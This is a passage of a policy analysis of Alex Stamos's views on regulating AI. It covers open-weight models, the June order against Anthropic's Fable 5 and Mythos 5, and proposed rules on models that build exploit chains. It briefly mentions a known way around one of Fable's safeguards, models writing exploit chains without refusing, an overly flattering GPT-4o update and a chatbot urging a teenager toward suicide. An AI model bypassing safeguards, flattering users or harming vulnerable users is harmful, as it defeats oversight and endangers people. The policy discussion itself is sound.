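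Stamos gives another reason to want open weights. After the US government's order took Fable and Mythos offline, he endorsed Provos's argument that companies would now keep an open-weight model as a backup. He told Hendrix that most companies had no automatic way to switch to another provider, and that those that did had often not tested their prompts on the replacement. He thought systems around the world would have failed if the government had withdrawn Opus 4.8 instead of the week-old Fable. No outside company or government can switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 that someone runs on their own servers, which makes the model useful as a backup but also makes it dangerous when a criminal runs it.

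### The open-weights letter and Stamos's position

In late July, both the American and Chinese governments signalled that they planned to rein in open-weight models, as Uren reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter against premature restrictions. The letter began with 25 signatories and had more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). OpenAI and Google signed after it was first published, but Anthropic did not sign.

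The signatories concede Stamos's main point, that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They answer that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that many outside researchers can find and fix weaknesses in an open model. They add that dependence on a few closed models creates single points of failure, as the order against Fable had just shown.

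In a reply published by Anthropic, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argues that barring US businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. But he doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, a capable model might help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while a defence could take years. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

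Testing before release is more useful for open weights than for hosted models, because open weights can't be recalled once they are released. Testing also needs a government willing to stop a release, and Amodei accepts that it would have to include China to be effective. The Next Web quotes critics who attribute Anthropic's absence from the letter to commercial interest. Anthropic does sell hosted models, but many signatories sell chips, cloud services or products that benefit from free models.

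All the letter's signatories are organisations, so Stamos did not sign it himself. Corridor, his employer at the time, and Cognition, which he joined two months later, both signed it, but that doesn't prove what he thinks. In June he organised a separate letter about lifting the order against Fable and Mythos.

Stamos also did not say in his April or June interviews whether developers should be free to publish the weights of a model that can build exploit chains. He warned about such models and expected them to arrive regardless. He also called GLM-5.2 "amazing" and wanted officials to concentrate on getting AI to American defenders. He later discussed "the danger of open-weight cyber models" on the Big Technology podcast, according to its episode notes. He came closest to proposing a restriction when he told Hendrix that the government should have written safety rules, enforced specifically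 on the ability to create full exploit chains. If such a rule covered every model, it could prevent developers from publishing the weights of models with that ability, but Stamos did not draw that conclusion.

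## Whom he would regulate: the companies that train models or those that apply them

In June 2026 Stamos had good reason to say how AI should be regulated, because the US government had just issued an order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to a model developer, and he spent the following days campaigning against it.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). That Friday, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including its own staff. The company had roughly 90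 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter said officials feared that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could obtain the models. According to Bloomberg (2026), he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The government also told Anthropic that it knew of a way around one of Fable's safeguards, the same method Amazon had found. The Executive Brief's *In 24 hours, White House exports controls hit Anthropic’s Fable 5*, a secondhand summary of a news report, cites a White House official who said that the National Security Agency had seen Amazon's findings and that officials felt they had "proof". By that account, officials first urged Anthropic to withdraw Fable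 voluntarily, and Amodei asked for more time and information.

The fear of foreign spies makes more sense for Mythos 5, which builds exploit chains on request, than for Fable. But Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to partners it trusted, and Amazon tested Fable.

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Stamos told Hendrix that the legal authority for the order was "extremely, extremely thin", although he named a different statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Export control experts had similar doubts about the 2018 act. They told Reuters that customers generally use AI models remotely, and that the export regulations do not control remote access.

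### The open letter

Stamos organised a reply over the weekend, a letter titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It went to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, on Sunday 14 June, according to SC Media. It had more than 40 signatories that evening (Axios, *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) and about 100 the next day (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report, and people from Nvidia, Google and Zoom.

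The letter mainly argued that Anthropic's newest models were good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good" at it. The signatories said that Amazon had only got Fable to review code for security, which GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, could also do. Anthropic's own tests later supported this, as Kimi K2.7 was among the models that found the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. If so, taking Fable offline did not keep this capability from a foreign army, which could download Kimi K2.7.

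The government also treated OpenAI differently. On 22 June OpenAI released an update to GPT-5.5-Cyber, which scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities. Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, Axios reported, yet the White House let OpenAI's release go ahead. CyberGym does not measure exploit chains, so Mythos 5 may still have been the more dangerous model. Four days later OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

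Stamos called the order "vibes-based regulation". Nobody had written down what Fable was not allowed to do, so Anthropic could not know how to get Fable back. He compared the order to shutting down one of Amazon's main cloud regions because someone had found a small bug in its shopping site. He offered Hendrix two explanations without choosing between them: officials had overreacted to something they did not fully understand, or they were punishing a company they disliked. Anthropic had earlier refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A week after the order, President Trump said he did not see the company as a security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

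The letter is less convincing about the harm to defenders. It said the order had "taken the best models away from defenders", but Fable had been public for only three days, and the letter called its strict guardrails a "source of humor" among security people on launch day. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more, though to far fewer organisations. Stamos was also thinking of what defenders would have built next. He told Hendrix that Fable had looked very good for automating security operations and attack detection.

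### China and the American lead

Stamos also thought the order assumed that American models were far ahead of everyone else's. He told Axios that China might privately have very good models, and that it was "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. In the Hendrix interview, he imagined telling Lutnick and Cairncross, "You think we are winning. We are losing."

The evidence supports a weaker claim, that the United States still has a short lead. In June, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, put it at six to nine months. Stamos had said six to twelve months in April, and researchers later measured similar gaps. Outsiders cannot check what Chinese labs have in private. Pukar Hamal, who runs SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacks the advanced chips and data it needs to compete at the frontier.

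Stamos was more moderate when Hendrix asked whether the race was really existential. He said it was not totally zero-sum and that both countries would probably end up with models good enough for most purposes. He wanted to avoid an outcome where most of the world ran on Chinese models because American labs could not move forward.

A short lead over China is a good reason to get models to American defenders quickly, as Stamos recommends. It could also justify controlling a model that does something China cannot yet do. Mythos 5 might have been such a model in June, but China could already do the kind of bug-finding that Fable did.

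### How the order ended

Stamos had suggested that officials claim victory for the small changes Anthropic was making to its classifier, lift the restrictions and then move towards written rules. Something like the first two steps followed. On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he withdrew the order. By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier and promised to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

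The written rules did not follow. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reinstate the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal. The promises bind only Anthropic. An executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models, but ten days later Lutnick demanded a licence. Like Stamos, Anthropic now wants codified rules that apply equally to all frontier developers.

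### A rule about exploit chains

The rule Stamos described to Hendrix would apply only to the ability to create complete, usable exploit chains. It would not cover bug-finding, because that has become cheap and coding models need it.

In TWiT's *This Week in Tech 1056 transcript* (2025), Stamos said that only a relatively small number of teams, mostly in government service, had previously been able to find new vulnerabilities and write exploits for them. He feared that AI would raise every attacker to the next level of ability. A rule about exploit chains therefore targets the step that used to hold weaker attackers back. The open letter added that any such rule should rest on scientific evaluations, go through a democratic rulemaking process, give companies time to fix problems and do no more than public safety requires.

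It is hard to decide which models have the ability. Stamos told Axios that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration exploit into a fully autonomous attack chain. Soon afterwards he told Hendrix that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 would write full exploit chains without refusing. Both statements could be true if the other models will try and sometimes succeed, while Mythos succeeds far more often. But then the rule needs a threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency gives each model 100 up-to-date programs to attack, and Mythos 5 breaks into 40 and GPT-5.5 into three. A rule against any ability to build exploit chains would cover both models, while one with a threshold of ten programs would cover only Mythos 5.

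The rule would also have to specify whether it applies to a model's underlying ability or to what users can get out of the model. Fable presumably has the same ability as Mythos 5, but with safeguards that restrict its use. A rule about what users can get would probably allow Fable, but it would be much stricter on open-weight models, because their users can remove the safeguards.

Stamos uses aviation to show how enforcement should work. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has extensive rules and keeps its own staff in Boeing's factories. It grounds a plane only after something goes badly wrong, and Boeing then knows why and what it must do to get the plane flying again. He thinks Anthropic should have had the same certainty. He also agreed with Hendrix that evaluations would be much less transparent than aviation safety is if they were left to the intelligence agencies.

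The FAA is a good comparison for due process, but it implies more regulation than he seems to want. The FAA must certify a new type of airliner before it can carry passengers, so an AI equivalent would approve powerful models before release. A startup founder writing in the Los Angeles Times (2024) used aircraft testing, among other examples, to defend SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor later vetoed. The FAA regulates both airlines and manufacturers, so aviation gives no reason to choose between deployers and developers. The FAA can also ground every plane of a type, which nobody can do with a model that people have already downloaded.

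### Consumer products first

Stamos does not expect even a well-written rule for core models to achieve much, because of open weights. He told Hendrix that regulation should start with consumer use, where he thinks the vast majority of harm is happening. His examples were people who fall in love with chatbots, "AI psychosis" (an informal name for delusions linked to heavy chatbot use), and "nudifier" apps, which turn photographs of real people into fake nudes. He also described an intentionally addictive chatbot that suggests a teenager commit suicide to join it in the afterlife.

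He would accept either regulation or new liability rules that hold companies responsible for the damage when they apply AI irresponsibly. He said these should suit AI better than the rules of the social media era did, but did not go into detail. US law has largely protected social platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. A chatbot's operator has a weaker claim to that protection because users don't write the chatbot's answers.

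Many of these products run on open-weight models because those have fewer protections. A rule for OpenAI or Anthropic doesn't affect an app built on someone else's weights, while a rule for the app applies whichever model it uses. This reasoning works especially well for nudifiers. A trust and safety team looks for customers who misuse a product, but a nudifier's customers are using it as the seller intended, so the seller has no reason to stop them.

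The distinction between developers and deployers works less well for chatbots. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and how a chatbot treats a lonely or deluded user depends partly on its training. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. A law for deployers would cover OpenAI, but the company might have to change the core model to comply.

Stamos gave no figures for where most harm happens, and his similar pyramid of abuse and hacking also has no measurements behind it. On a podcast with the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, he called AI's threats to computer security much more dangerous and urgent than the "existential" ones that many people fear, according to Persuasion's *Alex Stamos on the Real Threat Posed By AI*. But he told Hendrix that cyber risks are much harder to regulate and that the security industry will have to deal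 with them itself.

This is consistent with the exploit-chain rule if the rule is a stopgap. Stamos said the letter described what regulation should be like "if we're going to have regulations". He expected the concern about exploit chains to seem silly within a year, once open-weight models had passed Mythos.

The stopgap may be worth more than Stamos allows, though. Without it, criminals could use the best hosted models to build exploit chains as soon as a company released them without safeguards. The stopgap would make criminals wait about six months for open-weight models to catch up. Stamos says defenders are racing to fix bugs, and the delay would give them much more time to do it.

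### Laws for developers and laws for deployers

California already has a law of each kind. SB 53 covers developers of the most powerful models. It requires large companies to publish their safety protocols and report critical incidents, such as major cyberattacks, within 15 days. It creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, according to a California State Senate press release. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, groups SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and bills in three other states, and reports that these measures are influencing a possible federal bill.

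SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers anyone who offers a companion chatbot to Californians. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if they could reasonably think otherwise, and must have a published procedure for handling talk of suicide. At least every three hours, the operator must remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

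SB 243 is much closer to what Stamos asked for. A small company that built a companion chatbot on GLM-5.2 would have to obey SB 243 but not SB 53. But SB 243 does not ban addictive design, which was part of his complaint.

The federal Take It Down Act of 2025 covers intimate deepfakes but mostly not the companies that apply AI models to make them. It makes it a crime to publish real or fake intimate images of people without their consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. But a nudifier app that sends a picture only to the customer who ordered it has probably not published anything, so it can stay in business even when the law punishes the customer for posting the picture and makes the platform delete it.

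### Which companies the law can reach

The founder who defended SB 1047 objected to regulating only harmful uses of AI, because cyberattacks are already illegal and the law should prevent harm. This is a good objection to laws that only punish users. It is much weaker against a law like SB 243, which sets rules for how companies run their products before anyone gets hurt. The objection remains strong for exploit chains, because an attacker can use a model directly, without going through a consumer product.

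Stamos objects to regulating core models because Chinese labs can publish theirs whatever American law says. The seller of a nudifier app can also be abroad, or anonymous, but needs a steady supply of customers, whereas a lab has to publish its weights only once. To find customers and get paid, the seller will usually depend on app stores, advertising or card payments, and the companies that provide those are easier to identify. None of this would stop someone who runs a free image model at home.

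American developers of open-weight models are easy enough to regulate. One option is tiered release, in which a developer opens a model to wider groups in stages and publishes the weights last, if at all. OpenAI did this voluntarily in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model, publishing successively larger versions over nine months. A law could require something similar for any model that can build exploit chains, so that defenders get it first. The law would not bind Chinese labs unless China adopted a similar one. That seemed more plausible by late July, when both governments had signalled plans to restrict open-weight models, than in June, when Stamos spoke to Hendrix.

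The choice between developers and deployers also leaves out companies that host models they did not train. Stamos expected people to run GLM-5.2 in American data centres. The companies hosting it there may not sell any consumer product, but they are subject to US law and could monitor its use for abuse. A gang with its own hardware would avoid them, but many smaller criminals could not.
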